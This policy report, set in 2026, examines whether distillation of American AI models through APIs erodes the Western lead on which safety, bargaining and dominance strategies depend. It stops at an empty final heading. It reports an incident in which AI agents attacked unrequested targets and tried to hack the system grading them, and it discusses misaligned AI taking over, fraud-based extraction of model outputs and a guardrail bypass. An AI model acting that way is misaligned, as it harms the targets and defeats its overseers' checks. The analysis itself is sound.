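# Whether leakage of AI capabilities through APIs undermines strategies built on a Western lead

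## What an AI lead is and how capabilities leave through an API

A handful of American companies make the most capable AI models of 2026, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. Several strategies for dealing with very powerful AI depend on that gap. They assume that the United States and its allies will stay ahead of China long enough to do safety work, to bargain, or simply to dominate. But the American companies also sell access to their models, and a rival that buys access can train its own model on the answers. In this report, leakage means that a rival gains capability from a model's outputs without stealing the model itself. People who work on AI policy disagree about how much of the lead is lost this way and whether the strategies can still work.

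### What it means to be months ahead

In this debate, a lead is a length of time. If an American model first passes some test in January and a Chinese model first passes it in August, the American lead on that test is seven months. The lead can differ from test to test. In May 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put China six to 12 months behind on the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). A comparison of coding assistants might give a different number, and both could be right. A lead in months also doesn't measure the difference in ability, because models improve more in six months when progress is faster.

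Here, "the frontier" means the most capable models in existence, including any that outsiders cannot use. In late June 2026, for example, Anthropic could offer its Mythos 5 model only to a group of approved American organisations. Rivals cannot buy answers from a model that is not sold to them, so leakage normally starts when a model goes on sale.

The Western lead in AI is, for most purposes, the margin that a few firms hold over Chinese competitors such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as the developers whose systems rivals might want to copy. All are American except Google DeepMind, which is American-owned but has its head office in London. Allied countries matter a good deal for chips, since they make much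 of the equipment and host many of the data centres, but they matter less for models.

### How one model learns from another

Developers train a large language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text, including much of the public internet. This produces the weights, a very long list of numbers that lets whoever holds it run and alter the model. Post-training then makes the model useful. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects good solutions to problems and trains the model to imitate them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts problems without being given solutions, a program checks the results, for example by running tests on code, and training reinforces whatever led to success. CNAS points out that SFT helps with RLVR because the model then solves more of the problems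 and has more successes to learn from.

Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). The word covers two procedures that are easy to confuse. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each token it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After the words "the bug is in the", a teacher might put 70% on "loop" and 20% on "parser", and spread the rest over many thousands of others. In the classic form of distillation the student learns to match the whole list. If $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities, $x$ is the text so far and $v$ runs over the vocabulary, training pushes down

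$$-\sum_v p_T(v\mid x)\,\log p_S(v\mid x).$$

That requires the full list of probabilities, which the teacher's owner has but its customers don't. Customers use an API, a paid interface through which their programs send requests to a model that stays on its owner's servers. The API returns text and, at most, probabilities for a few leading candidates.

The dispute between Washington and Beijing is about training on that text. The student is trained only on the token $y$ that the teacher produced, by lowering $-\log p_S(y\mid x)$. This gives the student less information per token, since "loop" alone doesn't show that "parser" was also plausible. Over many answers drawn from the teacher's own probabilities, the average of $-\log p_S(y\mid x)$ equals the sum above, so a buyer can partly make up for the missing list by buying more answers. But buying more answers doesn't recover text that the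 teacher's owner withholds, and many American developers now hide their models' chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that precedes an answer.

Suppose an engineer in China, whose company's model is poor at repairing software, wants Claude, Anthropic's model, to find and fix the fault in a broken program. The engineer can't send the prompt directly to Anthropic, which sells no commercial access in China, but can send it through a proxy service that resells access using a large stock of fraudulent accounts. The proxy passes the prompt to Anthropic's API or to a cloud company that also serves Claude. The model's weights stay on the provider's machines, and only text comes back. The engineer runs the repaired program against its tests, discards the answer if it fails, and otherwise saves the prompt and answer as a training example. During SFT, this example adjusts the weights of the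 company's model so that it becomes more likely to give this answer to this prompt.

None of this has to look odd to the provider. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) includes an imitation of a prompt the company kept receiving, in which the sender asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning. Many ordinary customers write similar prompts, but these senders stood out because they submitted variations of it tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts.

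In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University publicly described a small project in which they selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with the cheaper GPT-4o mini, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, recounts the project. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is reusing the result of one expensive query. The American model answers once, and the question and answer can then be used to train any number of later models.

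Besides training a student model to imitate answers bought from a stronger model, a developer can use the stronger model to write practice problems, remove errors from a dataset, or grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. Grading matters most when no simple program can judge the quality of the work, such as when a model has converted an entire codebase to another programming language. This report later discusses which abilities transfer well by these methods and which hardly transfer at all.

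### What export controls restrict, and why answers escape them

The United States tries to keep the lead mainly by controlling hardware. Under its export controls, companies need a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to supply China with advanced AI chips or the equipment to make them. Allied governments limit some of the same trade. The aim is to limit China's compute, the computing power used to train, test and run models.

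The controls depend on where the buyer is based or owned, as well as where the goods are sent. Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, explained that under guidance of 31 May, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a licence wherever in the world it takes delivery. Some chips can still be licensed for China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker ships for use in the United States, and the buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users. Remote use had become a sizeable gap in the controls, because Chinese companies could rent Nvidia processors in foreign data centres without importing any. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department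 responded in November 2026 with a rule on chip sales to third-party data centres abroad. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

All of these rules concern chips, whereas a model's answer is text. The Commerce Department has long held that using software on someone else's servers is not an export so long as no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) traces that position to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, on which the industry still relies. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would give the bureau authority over remote access, and the law firm takes the bill as a sign that the bureau lacks it now. Chinese developers who buy answers from Claude are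 still using American computing infrastructure, which spares some of their own scarce chips.

The Commerce Department has treated API access as an export once. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Public reports traced the order to a way of bypassing the models' guardrails and reaching their hacking abilities, which is a separate concern from distillation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the restrictions on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards (Washington Examiner, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*). That same week, Osmonbekov (2026) wrote in Fortune that export controls do not cover unauthorised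 distillation at scale.

The remaining restrictions are contractual. Distillation itself is legal, and American companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms forbid it without permission. A developer that breaks these terms risks losing its accounts, a much lighter penalty than those for breaking the chip rules.

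### The accusations and the evidence for them

OpenAI began privately raising concerns about DeepSeek in Washington in early 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. Its accusations became public record in 2026 with a letter of 12 February to the House of Representatives' select committee on China. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, cites the letter in his testimony to the same committee. In passages printed by Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work and reported "new, obfuscated methods" of getting around its defences. In a more detailed passage carried by The News, OpenAI alleged that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that masked where the requests came from, and that employees had written code to collect outputs automatically for distillation. DeepSeek did not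 immediately respond. The allegations are specific, but they are one company's statements about a competitor.

On 23 February, Anthropic reported over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to three Chinese companies. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for over 150,000, or about 1% of the total. Some of DeepSeek's requests had Claude grade answers against a rubric. Others asked it to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out, which is a way to obtain a substitute for the hidden chain of thought.

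Anthropic said it based these claims on IP addresses, request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, payment methods shared by DeepSeek's accounts, and in some cases confirmation from other companies that had seen the same actors. Outsiders cannot check the logs, and Anthropic has an interest in the claims being believed, since it sells the models and has long supported export controls. Still, the behaviour is hard to explain innocently. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. It seems well supported that the traffic existed and served to gather training data, but Anthropic's logs cannot show what effect it had on the finished Chinese models.

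The White House made the accusation an official finding on 23 April in a memorandum known as NSTM-4. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities based principally in China, and promised that the administration would work with American companies to identify them, PBS News (2026) reported. He also made two qualifications that later retellings tend to omit. He said that the copies do not reproduce the full capabilities of the originals, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), and he doubted that their abilities would hold up as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

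The largest single allegation came in June. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026), a Reuters report, describes a letter in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 a day, and the total is higher than that of the three companies in the February report combined.

In response, Chinese officials at talks in Chengdu in July called distillation a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. On 27 July China's commerce ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

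On 8 September three American agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, published a joint advisory that named six companies. They went further than Kratsios had. Distillation, they wrote in a passage that CyberScoop quotes, forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. They added that DeepSeek's celebrated training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of data from malicious distillation. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* sets out the allegations company by company:

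| Company | Period | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | since late 2024 | organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models |
| Moonshot AI | from mid-2025 | millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT, for its Kimi models |
| Alibaba | late 2025 | distillation of Claude and GPT-5, for its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | no date given | extraction of chains of thought and reinforcement learning data; attempted prompt injection against Claude Code |
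| StepFun | late 2025 and early 2026 | extraction of reasoning and coding capability |
| Z.AI | by mid-2026 | billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus |

The agencies were much more careful about the Chinese state's role. They said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered them. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies answered requests for comment.

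The evidence that anyone can check comes from papers in which Chinese researchers describe their own methods. In July, Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patents and found that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train smaller, specialised ones, according to its report carried by MyJoyOnline. The November investigation covered more than 300 documents, including patents, recruitment notices and government papers. In April 2025, for example, Alibaba researchers described using two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, to write non-Chinese training examples, which the researchers polished and graded before training small Qwen models on them. Alibaba's training on OpenAI's outputs is therefore on the public record, while the 28.8 million exchanges with Claude remain Anthropic's allegation.

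These papers show that the practice is common and open. But they mostly concern small or specialised models, and do not show how much it contributed to the Chinese flagship models. The people Reuters spoke to disagreed about that. A US official said Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

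## Strategies that depend on staying ahead

How much that disagreement matters depends on what the lead is for. Some people want to use up the lead by slowing American AI development at a critical moment, to allow time to make the systems safe. Others want to bargain with it, so that countries outside an American-led coalition would rather join than compete. Others want to keep and lengthen it because of the military and economic power they expect it to bring. Many people hold more than one of these views. Amodei has argued for all three at one time or another, and most of the difficulties in combining them appear in his writing.

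### Spending the lead on safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of this strategy in 2024, in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* of *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI systems to take over AI research, with each generation helping to build the next. He expected this process, called recursive self-improvement, to lead to superintelligence (AI much smarter than the smartest people), possibly within months. The safety problem in that period is alignment, which means getting AI systems to reliably do what their developers intend, even when the systems are smarter than the people checking them.

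Aschenbrenner wanted the leading country to be able to "cash in" part of its lead at that point. It might pause for six months in the middle of the acceleration to gain more assurance, or put a large share of its compute into alignment research while its rivals used theirs to make models more capable. Rivals would gain ground either way, so the length of the lead limits how much of this a country can do. He thought a two-month lead would leave no margin, and fear of a Chinese superintelligence would drive American developers to continue without pausing. A two-year lead would still be a year and a half after a six-month pause. He was measuring the lead around the arrival of superintelligence, when progress would be much faster than in 2024, so a two-year lead would mean a far larger gap in ability than it does now.

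He expected the American advantage to lie mostly in algorithms, the methods for training models. He guessed that in a few years, better algorithms might be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. He was less confident about hardware, because he thought China could probably make adequate chips in quantity and would build power stations faster. He therefore stressed the danger of theft. A spy could steal the weights, or could learn the main ideas behind a new training method in an hour-long phone call. Buying answers through an API requires no spy, but it erodes the same advantage more slowly and less completely.

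A year later, a scenario called *AI 2027* told a similar story as fiction, with two endings. In one, the leading American company keeps racing and its AI systems escape human control. In the other, the company slows down, goes back to systems whose reasoning people can read, and still finishes ahead of its Chinese rival. The second ending requires a lead long enough to survive the slowdown. AI Futures Project's later *AI 2040* (Larsen, Kokotajlo and others) does not treat even that ending as a happy one. It says the earlier scenario predicted "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power", which means a country could use its lead well and still end up with a few people in charge of everything.

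In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, offered a more detailed set of possible plans, labelled A to D and sorted by how much time would be available for safety. Plan A assumes an international agreement. In Plan D, the leading company may keep training stronger models whatever its safety staff think. Plan C falls between these, with a responsible company that is one to 12 months ahead and willing to slow down for several of those months. Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen have written a rough draft of what such a company should do, which another writer has condensed in *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* ("distillation" here means a summary).

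Under this plan the company at first keeps making its models more capable while using them to speed up safety research. By default, it pauses when the models have enough general ability that they could run AI development themselves, including the safety work, if people could trust them. It then uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy, and after that hands the work over to them. The advantage of pausing late is that, if AI systems do most of the research, a month of pause produces more safety research with better systems than with worse ones. The drawback is that the company must first control systems that are closer to being dangerous.

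The plan also keeps part of the lead in reserve, because the AI systems will need time after the handover to build safe successors. A company with a five-month lead therefore can't pause for all five months. A company with a much longer lead can take an earlier pause as well as the late one. Greenblatt and Larsen consider takeover by misaligned AI arguably the most likely outcome even if a company with a lead of one to 12 months follows the plan. Plan C is advice for making the best of a short lead, and it doesn't show that a short lead is enough.

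In Plan C, a company's rivals include other American companies, so the lead it can use also depends on how far ahead of them it is. Suppose Anthropic is ten months ahead of every Chinese developer and two months ahead of OpenAI. If OpenAI won't slow down, Anthropic can use only two of those ten months for safety. The leading American companies have to slow down together to make the whole Western lead available for safety.

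The roadmap includes one case in which leakage reduces the downside of slowing down. Suppose American companies coordinate well but guard their secrets badly, and China advances mainly by using American models and algorithms that leak. Then an early slowdown in America slows China too, and is "basically free". American companies could move at whatever speed China would manage by itself and use the extra time to prepare. Greenblatt and Larsen are considering weak security around weights and algorithms, but their reasoning applies at least partly to API leakage, since a company that relies on a rival's answers also has to wait for the rival's next model. How far it applies depends on how much Chinese developers could do unaided, which American officials and people close to the Chinese companies disagree about.

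### Pacing the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei took up the problem of getting companies to slow down together. He proposed slowing the growth of capabilities without halting training, so that safety work could keep up. He gave two reasons for the timing. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was increasingly doing the work of building its successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Although the damage was minimal, he worried that in six to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

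The plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices, its training processes and its finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, without waiting for the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult, so this step needs government support.
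3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that everyone is complying.

The evaluators come first because a promise to go slowly is worth little if competitors can't tell whether the company is keeping it. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would also bring in evaluators with employee-like access. His reply is a promising start on the first step, but it reveals less about the second, which would require the companies to give something up.

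Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak to show the problems researchers needed to study. He compares studying those models to learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show those problems, so researchers could now use the extra time to study them.

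However, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party (reported in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). If they slow by more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead. If the whole lead is roughly the six to 12 months he estimated in May for cyber capabilities, using all of it would provide at best the lower end of the year or two he wants. Either the lead has to grow first or China has to slow down too.

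In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, restated the third step of his plan as seeking coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". The essay also outlines American legislation that would require companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and give embedded evaluators access. The law would also limit how fast AI may improve AI, so that the process never becomes fully self-driven, and would pace the frontier as a whole. He still rejects a complete stop, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be the first to build very powerful AI. Even in his most cautious proposal, then, competition from Chinese developers limits how cautious the United States can be.

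On 30 November, OpenAI proposed limits on capability that the labs would agree among themselves. Such an agreement binds only the companies that join. If the Chinese developers stay out, the limits can be strict only while those developers are far behind, so the proposal then depends on the lead much as Amodei's does. A government that acted alone would have the same problem. Greenblatt and Larsen note that Plan C also suits a scenario in which the United States regulates its companies as tightly as it can without losing to China.

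The *AI 2040* scenario, which AI Futures Project announced as a recommendation, not a prediction, takes the cooperative route much further. In its Plan A, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as essentially an arms control deal in which the two countries jointly regulate frontier development, so that neither has to fear that the other will cut corners and race ahead. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project likewise spoke of roughly a decade of slower and more transparent development.

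Nobody expects a lead long enough to allow a ten-year delay, so Plan A doesn't rely on having a lead. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. A developer that copied an American model under this plan would gain little that it couldn't get openly. But the plan needs a working agreement between the United States and China, and Aschenbrenner thought such agreements very unlikely to hold around the time of superintelligence. If being a few months ahead could be decisive, each side would be tempted to break the deal in secret and would expect the other to do the same. In his view, Cold War arms control was stable because both sides kept thousands of warheads, so cheating by adding a few more changed nothing. Plan A's answer is to deliberately create "mutually assured compute destruction", modelled on nuclear deterrence.

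### Bargaining from a position of strength

Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed what he called an entente, in which a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, build up AI quickly and delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would then use AI to gain military superiority, which would deter others from fighting it, and offer a share of the economic and medical benefits to countries that joined. As more countries joined, the remaining opponents would become isolated, until they too were better off taking the offer than competing.

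Amodei did not say how many months of advantage the coalition would need, and he allowed that the advantage might be temporary. It would have to be large enough for the adversary to notice and believe in. Aschenbrenner is more definite about the timing. In *Situational Awareness*, he proposes that the United States offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win decisively. China would accept safety norms and limits on proliferation in return for a guarantee of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. Aschenbrenner's precedent is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which countries gave up nuclear weapons in exchange for help with civilian nuclear power.

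This seems to me the kind of strategy in which a rival's expectations matter most.

A Chinese government that expects to catch up within months, partly by training on the outputs of American models, has more reason to wait and less reason to negotiate than one that expects to stay two years behind. Leakage also makes official access to American models a weaker incentive, because a country that can already copy much of what they do gains less from that access. The coalition could still offer other things, such as chips and data centres to run the models on.

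In *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese AI experts but argues that they will go best while the United States has a large lead in capabilities. The paper offers little evidence for this. The opposite is also plausible, since a government that feels it is losing may suspect that safety rules are meant to keep it behind.

Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* objects to the coalition itself, arguing that if the risks are as large as Amodei describes, governance can't stop at the coalition's border. The institute wants a United Nations process for verifying frontier AI, and a body, with legitimacy beyond any one coalition, that could certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. The objection is persuasive when the danger is a misaligned system, because a coalition without China leaves out the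 other country that is close to building one. Amodei's third step partly answers it. But a United Nations body could restrict very little without the consent of Washington and Beijing.

### Dominance

American officials tend to describe the goal in broader terms. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* refers to the country's "path to AI dominance" and links it to building far more electricity generation. Part of the advantage it seeks is in using AI. Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* notes that the plan relies on startups, manufacturers, scientists and federal agencies as well as on having the strongest models. Before Donald Trump returned to office, The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Can Keep America’s AI Advantage* (2025), an opinion article by Amodei and the former White House official Matt Pottinger, urged him to establish a "historic advantage" for the United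 States and the free world. This language doesn't specify a lead in months or suggest that the advantage should ever end.

Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of a few years might bring military dominance. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had weapons some 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost tens of thousands of people and more than 3,000 tanks. If superintelligence compresses a century of military progress into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years could matter as much as the coalition's did. He thinks such a lead might even let its holder disable an opponent's nuclear weapons, and that a few months could be enough if progress accelerated very quickly. The comparison with the coalition's lead is arithmetic about the speed of progress. Dominance would also depend on how quickly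 new designs become working weapons in large numbers, which he acknowledges could slow things down.

Anthropic's *2028* argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months in frontier capabilities if they act now. It illustrates the choice of whether to act with two scenarios for that year.

In the first scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is still growing. When an American lab releases a much more capable model in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use that time to set the rules for AI and to repair weaknesses in their own computer systems before China can exploit them. Most of the world economy runs on American AI. The advantage attracts allies, who enlarge the market for American AI and strengthen the coalition. The United States also gains leverage over Beijing in trade and AI governance.

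In the second scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind and slightly worse, but China adopts them faster in its economy and armed forces. Its companies sell cheaper models around the world, which run in Huawei and Alibaba data centres, and its military hackers gain further access to critical infrastructure in the United States and most other countries. Democracies get no security advantage from developing the technology first.

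The second scenario sounds a lot like 2026. Anthropic estimated in the paper that American systems were "at least several months ahead". So by the company's own account, the current lead is close to the one that fails in 2028, and preserving it would not be enough. Anthropic proposes closing the gaps in the chip controls and curbing distillation, which it regards as the two things keeping Chinese labs close.

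Anthropic sees the competition taking place on four fronts: models, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and resilience, meaning a country's ability to stay politically stable while AI transforms its economy. It considers models the most important, but warns that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster and selling them more widely. Efforts to win on distribution can also make it harder to protect the lead in models. To win distribution, American companies must sell access to as many foreign customers as possible, but those sales also make proxy services harder to detect. Anthropic recommends both promoting American AI exports and restricting Chinese access to the models. These policies are compatible in principle, but hard to carry out together when anyone can resell the products.

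Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, asks what the lead is in. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has more robots, more factories and wider use of AI in its offices and hospitals. He thinks an advantage counts only if it changes what one side can do to the other, for example if one country's AI can break into weapons systems and the other's can't detect it. This is a fair criticism of much official language. It applies less to Anthropic, which names several areas and gives a figure, though only for the models.

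Bauschard also thinks an overwhelming lead could provoke the conflict it is meant to prevent. He cites a March 2025 warning from FP Analytics that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Aschenbrenner, too, expects strong incentives for a first strike in this period, and his offer to China is partly meant to avoid a last desperate attack. A longer lead allows more time for safety but also increases the other side's incentive to act early.

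### Why the same months can't serve every strategy

Suppose that in 2028 the United States has a lead of 18 months, the middle of the range Anthropic hopes for. If American companies then slow down for a year to work on alignment while China continues at the same speed, the lead shrinks to six months. The United States may have much safer AI, but it has moved most of the way from Anthropic's first scenario to its second. If it keeps all 18 months, it gains the military and commercial advantage but forgoes the extra year of safety work. Anthropic's first scenario describes a lead that is still growing, so nobody in that scenario has used the lead to slow down.

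Bargaining and stopping for safety both use up the same months of lead. Under Aschenbrenner's plan, the United States offers China a deal once victory is certain. But he also wants to be able to stop for safety during the dangerous acceleration, which may come earlier, and every month of delay makes the later victory less certain. An early deal would avoid this conflict, if China would accept one before it had clearly lost.

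People who care mainly about winning have noticed the conflict. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) attacked Amodei's proposal on those grounds within days of his September essay. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei's reply in Part 2: there are other ways to restrain China, worries about China have to be weighed against safety, and the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei backs three bills on chips, Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, to slow China from outside while American companies slow themselves. Mowshowitz agrees with him, though he considers Anthropic's own safety standards woefully inadequate.

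Staying ahead and making AI safe conflict only in part. A country gains nothing from reaching superintelligence first if it can't control the result, and Bauschard asks why anyone assumes that it could. Even someone who wants only dominance should therefore be willing to give up some of the lead to work on alignment. Some safety work also causes no delay, because companies can do it alongside everything else. The dispute is over how many months to give up, and it gets sharper as the lead gets shorter. A government with a two-year lead could pause for six months and still negotiate from well ahead, but one with a six-month lead would have to choose between pausing and staying ahead.

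The table lists what each strategy requires of the Western lead. The last column assumes that leakage through APIs narrows that lead over Chinese developers.

| Strategy | Length of lead it needs | Kind of lead, and over whom | What leakage would do to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's delay for safety | About two years; two months leaves no margin | Algorithms and models, over China | Shorten the delay that the leader can afford |
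| Plan C | One to 12 months, most of it for a pause | One company's models, over every other developer | Shorten the pause; but slowing costs little if rivals advance mainly by copying |
| Amodei's pacing | At least as long as any slowdown that China doesn't join; he hopes to gain a year or two | American models, over Chinese projects, with chip controls in support | Reduce how far democracies can slow down by themselves |
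| Entente | No figure; long enough for rivals to prefer joining | Models, chips and military power, over authoritarian states | Give rivals a reason to wait, and make the offered benefits worth less |
| Anthropic's first scenario for 2028 | 12 to 24 months, and growing | Models built on a lead in compute, plus adoption and distribution, over China | Push the outcome towards the second scenario |
| Official "AI dominance" | No figure and no end date | Models, energy, infrastructure and adoption, over all competitors | Weaken the lead in models but leave power stations and data centres in place |
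| Plan A of *AI 2040* | None once the agreement is in force | None; it relies on verification and deterrence | Very little, since the research is already public |

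## The case that leakage erases the lead

Some critics think that none of the strategies built on a lead can work, because the lead was never going to last. In July 2026 events seemed to bear them out. Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July, and the next day Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared that "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone". K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, recalled that some experts had put the American lead at three years or more in late 2022. It then fell to months and, with the July releases, seemingly to weeks. (Chow's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, belongs to Alibaba.)

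A claim like this rests on a few models and tests, and the next American release can overturn it. A more serious objection is that the lead will keep falling back to a few months whatever the Americans release, because of how AI companies pay for their work:

1. A frontier company has to sell access to its models, because sales pay for training the next ones.
2. Every sale shows the buyer what the model can do, and some of the buyers are rivals.
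3. A rival can learn from what it buys for far less than the leader spent on discovering it.
4. Each release gives the rival a better teacher, so the rival gains more from learning as the leader gets further ahead.
5. Therefore the leader's own spending keeps its rivals close behind, and its lead can't grow beyond some months.

In an early 2025 post that *DeepSeek Don't Panic* reproduces, Eric Gastfriend jokingly compared DeepSeek to a wakeboarder towed by the American companies' boat, with distillation as the rope. In this comparison, faster American progress also speeds up DeepSeek. Gastfriend used it to argue for export controls, but it can equally be used to argue against relying on a lead at all.

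### How well the premises hold up

AI companies sell access to their models and need the money. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gives research costs as the main reason these companies aren't yet profitable. But a company can sell access without immediately selling its best model, as Anthropic did when it limited Mythos 5 to approved organisations.

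Leakage matters most for recursive self-improvement, which many people expect to lock in the leader's advantage. Parker Whitfill doubts that it will. Suppose OpenAI's GPT-6 builds GPT-7, which builds GPT-8. A fast follower could then use GPT-8 to build its own GPT-9, without paying to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. People who replied pointed out that OpenAI could keep its best models for its own researchers and sell weaker ones, or limit how much outsiders can run them. But it is unclear how long a company can afford to hold back its best model, especially while other American companies are selling theirs.

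Few dispute that sales teach rivals something. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, considers a ban on distillation unenforceable because any customer, including a legitimate one, can turn outputs into training data. Rivals also learn from seeing that something is possible. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed once one had done it. Better account checks wouldn't have stopped several developers from following OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, within months of its release, some with several times less training compute. Nor would they have stopped a small academic team from coming close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

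The weakest premise is that learning is far cheaper than discovery. Anthropic supports it in a passage quoted in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, which says competitors can acquire abilities "in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost". Epoch AI's essay tentatively estimates that distillation makes a developer's compute go several times further, which probably isn't enough to make up for having ten times less of it. (In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, now Z.AI, combined.) Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, adds that fitting another model's outputs into one's own training is a research problem in itself, and the resulting model doesn't always improve. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, said that distillation can speed up or replace some phases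 of development but can't deliver a whole model. There is good evidence that particular skills are cheap to copy, but the argument depends on the same being true of everything that makes a frontier model, which is still an open question.

The claim that better teachers help more has a similar weakness. It assumes the follower gets the same access to each new release as to the last one, and the companies are trying to prevent that.

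### A capped lead and an erased one

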